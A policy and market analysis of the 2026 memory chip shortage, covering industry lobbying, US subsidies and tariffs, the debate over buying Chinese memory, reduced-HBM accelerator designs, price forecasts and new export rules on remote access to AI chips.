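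The manufacturers' case against intervention comes from SEMI's *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), a letter of 1 July to four cabinet secretaries. SEMI represents more than 3,000 companies in the chip industry, including all three big memory makers, as SiliconANGLE's *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* (2026) notes. The letter warns against "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions", which it says could prolong the "demand downturn". (Demand is booming, so SEMI presumably means the shortage.)

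This argument is fairly weak against price caps at the moment. A cap normally discourages companies from building factories, but memory prices are so far above costs that a moderate cap would still leave plenty of reason to build, and cleanrooms take years whatever the price of memory. The argument is stronger against government allocation. A manufacturer that expects the government to reassign its output can't make a reliable five-year promise to a customer, and the memory makers say such promises justify their new factories.

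SEMI accepts some market distortion, since it suggests tax credits for consumers to offset the higher price of electronics. With memory output fixed, a credit can't increase the number of laptops for sale. It would let buyers bid more for the same memory, and much of the money would go to the memory makers.

Buyers and sellers do agree that changing a product's design should be easier. Medical devices and cars often need a particular older chip, and switching chips can require new tests or official approval. SEMI wants the Food and Drug Administration to speed up approval for medical devices that use newer, more readily available memory, and the nine associations made a similar request. This would not increase the total supply of memory, but it would help some of the worst-off buyers and do little harm to anyone else.

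### Paying for new factories

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip factories in the United States. Micron received more than $6 billion of it for two factories in Idaho and one in New York. Samsung's award of $4.74 billion is for logic factories in Texas, and SK Hynix's $458 million is for a plant in Indiana that packages HBM. Of these three awards, only Micron's pays for factories that make DRAM wafers.

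In a letter published in July, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cites the Samsung and SK Hynix awards as examples of how the Biden administration was dealing with the coming shortage, and suggests that the Trump administration contributed to higher prices by interfering with the payments (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna overlooks that neither project would have added DRAM wafers, and that no factory started in 2025 could have been producing much by mid-2026. The letter's stronger complaint is about future investment. It quotes an industry source who calls it "challenging" to build memory factories in a country where the incentives are uncertain.

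The main projects with published plans are:

| Company and site | Product | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, Yongin, South Korea | DRAM | First cleanroom in February 2027 |
| Micron, Idaho, first factory | DRAM | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron, Singapore | HBM packaging | Mass production by the end of 2027 |
| Micron, Idaho, second factory | DRAM | In operation by the end of 2028 |
| Micron, New York | DRAM | Supply from 2030 |
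| Solidigm (SK Hynix), New York | Flash memory | No decision yet |

Public money has probably affected where these factories are built more than how many are built. Micron plans to invest $200 billion in the United States, and its award covers about 3% of that. The federal tax credit for chip factories is worth more, at 35% of qualifying investment. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* puts the cost of a new memory factory at $15–20 billion, so the credit could be worth $5–7 billion per factory if nearly all the spending qualifies. Companies must start construction by the end of 2026 to claim it. SEMI wants Congress to extend the deadline, because Micron's later New York factories could otherwise miss out.

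None of these proposals will end the shortage soon. According to CSIS, federal support should raise the American share of memory output from under 2% to 10% over the next decade. That would make the country less dependent on Asian factories, which is a good reason for the subsidies, but it would do little to help people who need memory in 2027.

Lutnick has also threatened tariffs. At the ground-breaking for Micron's New York site in January, he said that memory makers could "pay a 100% tariff, or they can build in America", according to TweakTown's *DRAM crisis could go into overdrive with new US memory tariffs*. In July he called on Samsung to make more memory in the United States, according to Farooqui's *US government wants Samsung to make more memory chips in the country* (2026). During a shortage, a 100% tariff would mostly hurt American buyers, because Samsung and SK Hynix could sell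 their memory elsewhere and American factories to replace it would be years away. Exemptions could soften the effect. Under a trade deal with Taiwan, Taiwanese companies that build chip factories in the United States can import up to 2.5 times the new capacity duty-free during construction, according to KBS World's *لوتنيك يحذر شركات تصنيع الرقائق الكورية والتايوانية من رسوم بنسبة 100%*.

Export controls can hinder the investment Lutnick wants. SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm is considering two flash-memory factories in New York for about $45 billion. It wants American equipment for its plant in Dalian, China, and argues that expanding there would help pay for New York. The Commerce Department has held up the licences. In November its export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, still opposed expanding or upgrading Chinese plants with American tools, according to The Standard's *SK Hynix's New York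 chip plans hit snag over US restrictions*. The New York factories would make storage chips, so they wouldn't relieve the shortage of DRAM or HBM.

South Korea is doing far more to expand supply. In mid-2026 its government launched a $584 billion chip programme under which Samsung and SK Hynix will build four new factories and double their memory capacity within five years, SiliconANGLE reports. Doubling in five years means capacity grows by about 15% a year. This is consistent with SEMI's forecast that the industry's output of bits will grow by 19% a year, if the number of bits per wafer also rises. Japan agreed in 2025 to pay up to about 500 billion yen towards Micron's expansion in Hiroshima. The European Chips Act concentrates on logic and power chips, and MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, expects no new memory capacity in Europe.

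### The risk of a later glut

Memory makers have often built too much. When prices are high they all expand, the new factories open at about the same time, and prices collapse. Prices fall so far because most of a factory's cost is in building it, so once it is built, the owner does better to keep running it at almost any price that covers materials, power and wages. Harvard's Willy Shih expects the cycle to repeat, telling Fortune (2026) that it will be the "same cycle, except bigger amplitude". *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), published by CSIS in September, also lists future overcapacity among the issues the shortage raises.

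Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* (2026) forecasts that DRAM capacity will grow 50% by 2028, more than six months earlier than the firm previously expected. Whether that is too much depends on how large the shortage is now and how fast demand grows. If customers would buy 120 units at a normal price and manufacturers can make 100, 50% growth would raise output to 150 units by 2028. Demand would have to grow by 25% in two years, or about 12% a year, to use all of it. If demand grew by 20% a year, it would reach 173 units, and the shortage would increase from 20 units to 23.

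A slowdown in AI would reduce demand for ordinary memory, because data centres would buy less server DRAM, and increase its supply, because manufacturers would move wafers from HBM back to other products. If HBM uses 20 of every 100 wafers and half of those move back, the supply of ordinary DRAM rises by 12.5% without any new factories.

In October, Elon Musk predicted that Chinese companies would produce large volumes of memory in 2028, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang doubted that supply would exceed demand even by 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Musk warned of a chip glut from China in 2028*. Musk's companies buy a lot of memory and would benefit from lower prices, and Nvidia's sales depend on continued spending on AI, so neither forecast is much use as independent evidence. Musk's remarks contributed to a fall of more than 10% in the shares of both Samsung and SK Hynix on 15 October,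 though the shares later recovered some of the loss.

South Korea has the most to lose. Its main share index fell by more than a quarter between 22 June and 16 July, and SK Hynix fell 38%, according to *Korea's Stock Market Crashed $1 Trillion* (Gray). American taxpayers have less at stake, but Micron's subsidised factories could easily open when the market is weak. A subsidy would probably change more decisions then than it does now, because a company losing money may cancel a factory that it would build without help in a boom.

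### Buying memory from China

YMTC is China's main maker of flash memory. CXMT, the Chinese DRAM maker that is also developing HBM, has about a tenth of the world DRAM market. In June 2026 the press reported that Apple was seeking US approval to buy from CXMT (Constantin, 2026, *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT*). Dell and HP were testing CXMT's memory. Apple argues that Chinese chips could relieve the shortage for non-sensitive consumer products, at least for a while.

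Several American rules already restrict the two companies:

| Rule | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's 1260H list | CXMT and YMTC | Identifies companies linked to China's military and limits the Pentagon's dealings with them |
| Entity List | YMTC | Suppliers need a licence to sell it American goods or technology |
| Limits on advanced chip factories | CXMT | Suppliers need a licence for equipment and parts used in those factories |
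| Defence act for fiscal year 2023 | CXMT and YMTC | Restricts federal purchases of products containing their chips, from December 2027 |

None of these rules forbids a private company to buy the chips. Lutnick said in August that the administration opposed Apple's plan, but as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips*, Apple can still legally buy them off the shelf. Akhter (2026), in *The True Cost of Cheap Chips*, reports that Apple has asked for assurances that CXMT won't face future sanctions. Apple has reason to worry, since the Pentagon removed both chipmakers from its list in February without explanation and then put them back.

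Imports would help AI, the argument goes, by freeing other manufacturers' wafers for HBM. If Apple put CXMT memory into 40 million phones with 12 GB each, Samsung and its competitors would no longer need to make those 480 million GB. At the three-to-one ratio, the same wafers could make 160 million GB of HBM, enough for about 555,000 of Nvidia's B300s. CXMT could supply the phones with a small part of its capacity. At the output per wafer implied by Burch's estimates, the order would take about 10,000 wafers a month. TechRadar's *Analysts forecast Chinese RAM surge through 2028* puts CXMT's current output at about 320,000 a month, though CXMT's older process fits less memory on each wafer.

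A serious problem with this argument is that CXMT already supplies Xiaomi, Honor, OPPO and other Chinese phone makers. If it sells Apple memory that would have gone to Xiaomi, then Xiaomi has to buy from Samsung, and no wafers are freed for HBM. Imports help the rest of the market only if they lead CXMT to make more memory, and during a shortage it is already expanding as fast as it can get equipment. Manufacturers would also need spare stacking and testing capacity to turn freed wafers into HBM. Buying from YMTC wouldn't free any DRAM wafers directly, since it sells flash.

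Apple may not save money by buying from CXMT. According to UA.News' *CXMT refuses to supply Apple with lower-priced memory chips*, CXMT refused in October to sell to Apple for less than Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron charge. That report is third-hand, but TechRadar also says that CXMT's memory costs about as much as Samsung's and will mostly stay in China.

Opposition in Congress comes from both parties. The Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat George Whitesides wrote to Lutnick in July that every purchase would "directly subsidize" the Chinese military's development of memory technology. They also fear a repeat of what happened with solar panels and steel. In their view, subsidised Chinese companies would take customers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which would then invest less and leave the United States dependent on China for an essential part of its AI hardware. iClarified's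 *Apple and Micron Clash Before Trump Over Blacklisted Chinese Memory Chips* (2026) reports that Micron, which competes with the Chinese memory makers, has urged the administration to reject Apple's plan.

For now the same fact that weakens Apple's argument weakens this one. CXMT sells everything it makes at very high margins, so an order from Apple would bring it little extra money, and the other three manufacturers have more customers than they can serve. The critics are more convincing about what happens later. Apple would have a reason to help CXMT improve its products and to lobby against limits on its equipment. In a glut, Apple's orders would also support CXMT at the expense of the other three. Better DRAM dies and steady income would both help it make HBM for Chinese accelerators. (While ordinary DRAM pays this well, though, CXMT has less reason to hurry with HBM.)

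The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026) makes three recommendations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) should tighten the restrictions on YMTC and quickly review whether to add CXMT to the Entity List. The government should prohibit American companies from buying either firm's memory for AI systems, data centres, federal computers or critical infrastructure. It should also work with South Korea, Japan and the European Union to keep Chinese memory out of allied supply chains. The proposed prohibition is much narrower than the rest of the letter and, as written, wouldn't cover memory for iPhones.

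Adding CXMT to the Entity List could make the general shortage worse. Analysts expect the company to reach 500,000 to 600,000 wafers a month in 2028. If the listing stopped all of that growth, the world would have 180,000 to 280,000 fewer wafers a month than expected, or 9% to 14% of its present capacity of about 2 million. The percentage loss in bits would be smaller, because CXMT's older process produces fewer bits per wafer. CXMT also has equipment in stock, so it would probably still grow somewhat. Someone who wants to keep China from making HBM may well accept the lost supply, but much of the effect would fall on people buying phones and laptops.

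The main compromise would limit Chinese memory to certain products. ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* favours allowing it in products for the Chinese market. CSIS's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, 2026) proposes sorting uses by risk. According to Báo Mới's *Khan hiếm chip nhớ nghiêm trọng tại Mỹ*, the proposal would keep Chinese chips out of government systems, defence and critical infrastructure, control them strictly in cars, medical equipment and connected devices, and consider them only for consumer electronics sold outside the United States. Senators led by Jim Banks and Chuck Schumer reject even this compromise and urged Apple not to use the chips in phones for China (Senator Jim Banks's office, *Senators Warn Apple not to Buy Memory from Chinese Companies*, 2026).

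Selling the phones only abroad would protect American users from tampered chips, but CXMT would still gain money and experience. Permission that ended with the shortage would address more of the critics' concerns, because the danger to other memory makers is greatest in a glut. But Apple has to test a supplier's chips and design them into a phone long before it sells the phone, and it is asking for assurance that the rules won't change afterwards.

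## Accelerators with less memory, and how much computing power is lost, autumn 2026

None of these proposals would add much HBM before 2028, so accelerator designers have looked for ways to use less of it. On 28 October 2026 SK Hynix told investors that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. The same day 이, a reporter for the South Korean news agency Newspim, wrote that Nvidia was considering 8-high stacks for its next accelerator, Rubin Ultra, instead of the 12-high stacks it had planned. Samsung and SK Hynix were reportedly preparing to mass-produce 8-high HBM4 for Nvidia from the second quarter of 2027.

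SK Hynix's figure may overstate real need, since a customer who expects to get half of an order has a reason to double it. Nvidia hasn't confirmed the change to Rubin Ultra, and the reports differ. In August, TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) listed four options that Nvidia was comparing. In September, Wang's *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (2026) described a move toward 8-high stacks. But in October, *Nvidia всё же не будет экономить?* (2026) relayed a report that most Rubin products would keep 12-high stacks. The reports are compatible if the last one mainly concerns the Rubin accelerators already in production.

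### Two accelerators or three

Rubin carries eight 12-high stacks, or 96 DRAM dies. The same 96 dies would make twelve 8-high stacks, enough for one and a half accelerators:

accelerators = DRAM dies ÷ (stacks per accelerator × dies per stack)

192 dies (576 GB) can supply two accelerators with 288 GB each or three with 192 GB each. Shorter stacks also fail less often, so at the illustrative 99% success rate per layer used earlier, the same number of dies supplies 1.56 times as many accelerators instead of 1.5 times.

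Denser dies can make up for some of the missing layers. HBM4E, due in 2027, should hold about 4 GB per die, compared with 3 GB for HBM4. The table applies these capacities to TrendForce's four options, assuming eight stacks per accelerator and the connection speeds TrendForce expects for each generation.

| Memory for Rubin Ultra | Capacity | Bandwidth | Accelerators from 9,600 dies |
|---|---|---|---|
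| 12-high HBM4E | 384 GB | 29–33 TB/s | 100 |
| 8-high HBM4E | 256 GB | 29–33 TB/s | 150 |
| 12-high HBM4 | 288 GB | 23–25 TB/s | 100 |
| 8-high HBM4 | 192 GB | 23–25 TB/s | 150 |

The two 8-high capacities match the 192 GB and 256 GB versions that Nvidia has tested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. Nvidia originally announced 1 TB in 16 stacks for a package with four logic dies, which it reportedly replaced in June with a package with two. Much of the fall from 1 TB therefore comes from making a smaller accelerator.

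SK Hynix points out that a customer who goes from 12-high HBM4 to 8-high HBM4E loses little capacity (11%, according to the table). But the denser dies are probably larger, so a wafer yields fewer of them. Samsung includes the growing size of HBM dies among the reasons supply can't rise faster, according to 이, in *삼성전자 "내년 실적 올해 넘는다"…HBM 완판에 2028년까지 공급난 전망*. The table's last column is therefore a fair comparison only within a generation.

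Removing layers doesn't reduce a stack's bandwidth, although some coverage assumes it does. A stack has the same number of data connections with eight DRAM dies as with twelve, and Micron's two versions of HBM3E are equally fast. Rubin's bandwidth fell in 2026 from a planned 22 TB/s to 19.2 TB/s, but its memory capacity stayed at 288 GB. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* shows that the cause was slower connections, which run at 9.375 gigabits per second each instead of about 10.75.

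TrendForce says several cloud companies are also considering using less HBM in their own accelerators. AMD's MI455X, by contrast, has 432 GB, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*. That would be enough memory for more than two Rubin Ultras with 192 GB each.

### Which tasks suffer

The effect on AI models depends on what share of the memory the weights take up. Suppose a cloud company serves the 70 GB model from earlier sections and keeps a full copy of the weights on every accelerator. The table compares the two ways of using 192 dies, at Rubin's bandwidth per accelerator. A short conversation needs 1.3 GB of cache, and a long one needs 42.9 GB.

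| | Two accelerators, 12-high | Three accelerators, 8-high |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 576 GB | 576 GB |
| Used for copies of the weights | 140 GB | 210 GB |
| Short conversations at once | 334 | 279 |
| Long conversations at once | 10 | 6 |
| Total bandwidth | 38.4 TB/s | 57.6 TB/s |
| Most tokens per second, short conversations | 22,300 | 28,100 |
| Most tokens per second, long conversations | 675 | 740 |

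The three smaller accelerators serve fewer people at once but produce more text: 26% more for short conversations and 10% more for long ones. Together they have 50% more bandwidth, and each has less cache to read for every token. Capacity falls most for long conversations because the third copy of the weights takes up memory that could have held caches. Agents that work for hours and build up a long history would have the same problem.

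The company can avoid the extra copy by splitting one set of weights across all three accelerators. Both groups then have room for 11 long conversations. But the accelerators have to exchange results for every token, and Rubin's links to its neighbours carry 3 TB/s, less than a sixth of its memory bandwidth.

Very large models have to be split across several accelerators anyway. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Reportedly Weighs Lower-Memory Rubin Ultra GPU Designs To Ease HBM Bottleneck* relays a warning that AI companies may need more of the reduced-memory accelerators to run them. A 500 GB model fits on two accelerators with 288 GB each but needs three with 192 GB each. Total memory worldwide does not fall, because the same memory dies still hold the same number of copies of the model. But a buyer with a fixed number of accelerators would lose memory. For example, the total in a university's only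 eight-accelerator server would drop from 2.3 TB to 1.5 TB.

Training also takes a lot of memory, because the accelerators hold the weights, intermediate results and the training algorithm's records. The largest runs already spread this data over thousands of accelerators, so less memory per accelerator would slow them mostly by adding communication. Reading prompts and running small models should be affected least, because arithmetic or memory bandwidth usually limits them before memory capacity does.

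### Compression and other kinds of memory

Software can reduce the need for memory without changes to the accelerator. In March 2026 Google publicised TurboQuant, a method for compressing the key-value cache. It applies a random rotation to each list of numbers in the cache, which spreads the information evenly across the list. It then rounds each number to a few bits and stores a small correction for the error. The reported memory saving was sixfold, and shares in several memory companies fell on the news.

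A sixfold saving on the cache is much less than a sixfold saving on memory. For one long conversation with the 70 GB model, the cache shrinks from 42.9 GB to about 7 GB, and the total falls from 113 GB to 77 GB, or by 32%. For one short conversation it falls by less than 2%. The method helps most when many long conversations share an accelerator. A 192 GB accelerator could then hold 17 of them instead of two, which more than makes up for the loss of four layers. (The comparison is with a cache stored at 16 bits per number. An operator already using 8 bits would save about half as much proportionally, a factor of three.)

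Smaller number formats reduce the memory that a model's weights take up. Storing the 70 GB model's weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves its size and doubles the maximum tokens per second for a single user. But Nvidia already advertises Rubin's top speed in a 4-bit format, so many customers have probably taken this saving into account. Going much below 4 bits tends to reduce accuracy, so there is less left to gain.

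Designers can also use GDDR, another type of DRAM, which saves more wafers than its low bandwidth would suggest. Matching one Rubin's 19.2 TB/s would take eleven RTX 5090 graphics cards, with 352 GB of GDDR7 in total. If GDDR7 is as compact as DDR5, that memory takes only as much wafer area as 117 GB of HBM. But eleven cards also need eleven large processors, while a Rubin has two logic dies, and the cards exchange data slowly. GDDR therefore eases the memory shortage by using more logic, which is also scarce.

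LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, is also in short supply. Nvidia uses it in its Vera processors, which sit beside the Rubin accelerators and manage their work. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026), the three manufacturers initially planned to supply only about 60% of the LPDDR Nvidia expected to need in 2027, so Nvidia halved the amount in each module. A designer who moved an accelerator from HBM to LPDDR would therefore still face a shortage.

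Some chips for running models avoid DRAM almost entirely and keep the weights in SRAM, a very fast memory on the logic die. SRAM takes up a lot of space. The first chip from Groq, an American designer, holds 230 MB, so the 70 GB model would need more than 300 of them. In Asianet Newsable's *SK hynix sees HBM demand outpacing supply for next three years*, an SK Hynix executive predicts that such chips will handle tasks that need very quick answers, while accelerators with HBM do the more complex work. SK Hynix has an obvious interest in saying so, but the number of SRAM chips required supports the prediction.

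### Do savings reduce demand?

If each token needs a third less memory, total demand for memory falls only if people generate less than 1.5 times as many tokens. In 2026, token use seems to have grown more than enough to offset the savings. The price of tokens fell by almost 60% between May and November, according to Nvidia's Colette Kress, yet customers renewing contracts for old Hopper accelerators agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that rents for the B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch. If cheaper tokens had left the cloud companies with spare accelerators, rents should have fallen.

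This doesn't prove that the savings caused the extra use. Models also became more capable over the same months, which would have attracted customers even at the old prices. Kress sells the accelerators and has an incentive to choose figures that make demand look strong. The contract price of DDR5 memory gives some independent support, since it rose severalfold in the year TurboQuant appeared.

While the shortage is this severe, it hardly matters which explanation is right. If SK Hynix's customers want twice what it can supply and all cut their needs by a third, they still want 1.33 times its supply. Fewer layers per stack would then mean more accelerators and no unsold memory. TrendForce similarly attributes the LPDDR cut to a lack of supply, not to weaker demand.

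The effect could reverse once supply catches up, because buyers who learn to manage with 8-high stacks during a shortage may well not go back to 12-high. On 24 November BNP Paribas cited Rubin Ultra's smaller memory as one reason to worry about the market in 2028, along with risks to the hyperscalers' building plans that year. It cut its target for Micron's share price from $1,700 to $775, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Downgraded, Price Target Cut By Almost $1,000*.

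### What HBM4 costs

HBM4 cost about $2.05 per gigabit in 2026, and TrendForce expects it to cost $3 to $5.50 in 2027, according to ITHome's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌*. HBM4E should cost more than $5 per gigabit. A 36 GB stack contains 288 gigabits.

An 8-high stack costs less than a 12-high one, but not a third less, because each needs its own base die. TrendForce expects the price per gigabit to be 10% to 20% higher, as UDN's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* explains. If that premium comes on top of the forecast prices, the HBM4 for one accelerator with eight stacks costs:

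| Price per gigabit | 12-high, 288 GB | 8-high, 192 GB |
|---|---|---|
| $2.05 (2026) | $4,700 | |
| $3.00 (low forecast for 2027) | $6,900 | $5,100–5,500 |
| $5.50 (high forecast for 2027) | $12,700 | $9,300–10,100 |

A designer who switches from 12-high to 8-high stacks saves 20% to 27% on memory for each accelerator but loses 33% of the capacity. The 8-high stacks will still cost more in 2027 than 12-high stacks did in 2026.

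TrendForce also expects the average price of all HBM to rise 121% in 2027. Part of that increase comes from customers moving to newer, more expensive generations, so it isn't a forecast for HBM4 alone.

HBM has become cheap compared with ordinary memory. It costs $16.40 per gigabyte ($2.05 per gigabit), while the DDR5 contract price reached about $24 per gigabyte in September. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) had already found the two selling at nearly the same price, although HBM costs about three times as much to make. Assuming HBM takes three times as much wafer area per gigabyte, the area used for one gigabyte of HBM could yield three gigabytes of DDR5, worth about $72. Big server customers may pay less than $24 per gigabyte for DDR5, but not by enough to close the gap.

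Manufacturers have therefore lost their old reason for favouring HBM for now, and buyers who want more of it must outbid buyers of ordinary DRAM. SK Hynix expects the difference in profitability between the two to narrow considerably in 2027, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Even so, a TrendForce forecast on DRAMeXchange has HBM taking 30% of the three companies' DRAM wafers by the end of 2027, up from 22% a year earlier. The three companies have contracts to honour, and presumably don't want to lose Nvidia over a price difference that may not last.

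### How much compute the shortage costs

Accelerator output in 2026 doesn't look low by past standards. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and that its data-centre revenue rose 110%. Revenue is an imperfect measure of output, because it also rises when prices go up or customers move to more expensive models.

Epoch AI's estimates of computing power give a better comparison. They put the world's AI compute at about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Nvidia's output in 2026 at 23 million. If accelerators were put to use as soon as they were produced, Nvidia alone would have raised the total to 39 million, 2.4 times the level at the end of 2025. For the total to triple, as in Epoch AI's projection, all other designers together would have had to add 9 million, which is plausible because Google's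 sales of its own accelerators also grew quickly.

Growth in packaging also suggests that the 2026 shortage has not pushed accelerator output below what the industry had forecast, although it has kept output below what customers wanted. TSMC has expanded CoWoS well beyond what DIGITIMES expected in mid-2025, and its customers would hardly have paid for so much more packaging if they had no memory to put in it.

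The effect may be larger in 2027. TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50% to 60%. An accelerator needs all its parts, so the slowest-growing input limits how many can be made. The table shows how many accelerators each input would allow if all the inputs had been equally scarce in 2026.

| Input | Accelerators possible in 2027 (2026 = 1) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, same memory per accelerator | 1.5–1.6 | TrendForce's forecast |
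| HBM, a third less per accelerator | 2.25–2.4 | The same forecast, with 8-high stacks throughout |
| CoWoS packaging | Just over 1.6 | TSMC's planned expansion |
| 3 nm logic | 1.7 | AI's share of wafers rises from 60% to 86%, and TSMC makes 20% more |
| Power | 1.5 | Secured power doubles, and each accelerator uses 30% more |

On these figures, unlimited memory would increase output by at most 7% before packaging became the limit, and power might prevent even that. The inputs are growing at such similar rates that removing any one limit adds little output. For the same reason, switching every accelerator to 8-high stacks would raise output by far less than half. Using these stacks in fewer than a fifth of accelerators would be enough to balance memory with packaging.

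If Nvidia does plan 8-high stacks for all of Rubin Ultra, it probably expects less HBM than TrendForce does, or more packaging than TSMC has promised. It is buying more packaging. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) describes agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and billions more in investment at Amkor's competitor SPIL. Nvidia may also want to spend less on memory.

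The power figure is the weakest in the table. SK Hynix cited a forecast that the power capacity secured for data centres would more than double in 2027, but a company can secure power years before it has a building to use it in. Ganglani reports that investors worry about bottlenecks in data-centre construction, one reason SK Hynix's shares had lost half their value since the middle of the year. If many buildings are late, accelerators will sit in warehouses and the memory shortage will matter less. Nvidia seems to worry more about memory. Its commitments to pay for supplies and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts.

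A higher estimate comes from SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, who expects memory production to stay 20% below demand until at least 2030 (Engadget). If this held for HBM, and every other input were available, customers would get a fifth fewer accelerators than they wanted. Chey's companies sell the memory, and the table suggests that other inputs would run short first, so a fifth is best treated as an upper limit. When the world's compute triples every year, a fifth less is equivalent to a delay of about two and a half months.

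The loss could be larger if new models are delayed. World Journal's *後黃仁勳時代 Nvidia VR傳延後放量* carries an unconfirmed industry report that a lack of HBM4 has pushed large-scale deliveries of Rubin from the end of 2026 into the first half of 2027. Rubin had already brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter, but that was less than a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so the report could still be true. A customer who gets a B300 instead of a Rubin has the same 288 GB of memory but only 42% of the bandwidth.

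The other is cost. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that hyperscalers will invest 50% more in 2027 than in 2026, and that memory's share of the total will rise from 47% to 68%. For every $100 invested in 2026, they would invest $150 in 2027, but the amount left for everything except memory would fall from $53 to $48, or by 9%. It is hard to see how they could buy 50% more accelerators, with the buildings and power to match, for 9% less money. Either hyperscalers will have to invest more than TrendForce expects, or other customers will have to buy a larger share of the accelerators, or output will grow more slowly than the supply of parts allows. The second is already happening to some extent, since Nvidia's sales to customers other than hyperscalers nearly tripled in the year to October.

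### When the shortage might end

Forecasts range from prices levelling off in 2027 to a shortage lasting until 2030, and memory sellers mostly give the later dates.

| Who | Forecast | Position |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Supply stays short until 2030 | Sells memory |
| Samsung | Market stays tight through 2028 | Sells memory |
| Micron | Demand exceeds supply in 2027 and 2028, with no date for balance | Sells memory |
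| TrendForce | Ordinary DRAM doesn't get cheaper before the end of 2027 | Sells market research |
| Counterpoint | Ordinary DRAM prices stabilise around mid-2027 | Sells market research |
| BNP Paribas | Risks to demand in 2028 | Advises investors |
| Acer's chief executive | Prices could level off in 2027 | Buys memory |

Samsung's forecast comes from Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026), and Counterpoint's from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

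The manufacturers profit from high prices. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that SK Hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit. Manufacturers also gain from forecasting that high prices will last. SK Hynix's shares rose 10.9% on the day it predicted a shortage until 2030. Samsung gave a shorter forecast the next day, and its shares fell by as much as 6.2%. A Morningstar analyst attributed the fall to the less bullish outlook, though others said investors were disappointed that Samsung had announced no new payments to shareholders.

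Samsung also says that its extra investment in 2027 will add little to output in 2028, which is believable given how long memory factories take to build. New Chinese production could arrive a little sooner, since CXMT expects volume output from its Shanghai factory in 2027, but the factory will make ordinary DRAM at first.

TrendForce's quarterly forecasts imply that ordinary DRAM will cost 8% to 31% more at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. This would be a much slower rise than in 2026, but buyers would still be paying record prices.

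When the shortage ends depends mostly on how fast demand grows, which nobody knows. Suppose supply is 20% below demand at the end of 2026 and grows by 25% a year, roughly what SK Hynix expects for DRAM in 2027. If demand grows by 10% a year, supply catches up in the autumn of 2028. If demand grows by 15%, it takes until the second half of 2029, and at 20% until the middle of 2032.

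## Measuring and tracking computing power when memory is scarce, November 2026

Two accelerators can have the same processor but very different amounts of memory, and during a shortage the memory often matters more. The main American measure of a chip's computing power, total processing performance (TPP), counts only arithmetic. TPP became more important on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Suppliers now need a licence to send accelerators to any data centre outside the United States that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP.

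### Renting accelerators abroad

Earlier rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the best accelerators but did little to stop them from renting the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling access to computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, as companies built data centres there to serve customers in China.

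The new limit applies to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It applies to the combined TPP of all the chips they can use. Data centres that share work as a single system count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting the chips between two linked buildings. The limit also covers a customer outside China that trains models for a Chinese company. BIS reviews licence applications case by case. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content and doesn't cover data centres in the United States.

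It is less clear whether each Chinese customer gets its own allowance. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another, and the law firms' summaries differ in the same way. If the limit applies to each company separately, a data centre with ten unrelated Chinese customers could give them almost 120 million TPP in total.

Suppliers must investigate their customers' customers by obtaining the data centre's own checks, including who owns or controls each client, and must be able to show these to BIS. If the data centre refuses to provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An operator that starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after delivery needs a licence for the chips it already has. One that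 was doing so before the rule came out has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

BIS now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Shipments to American companies' data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporter files a monthly report listing every shipment.

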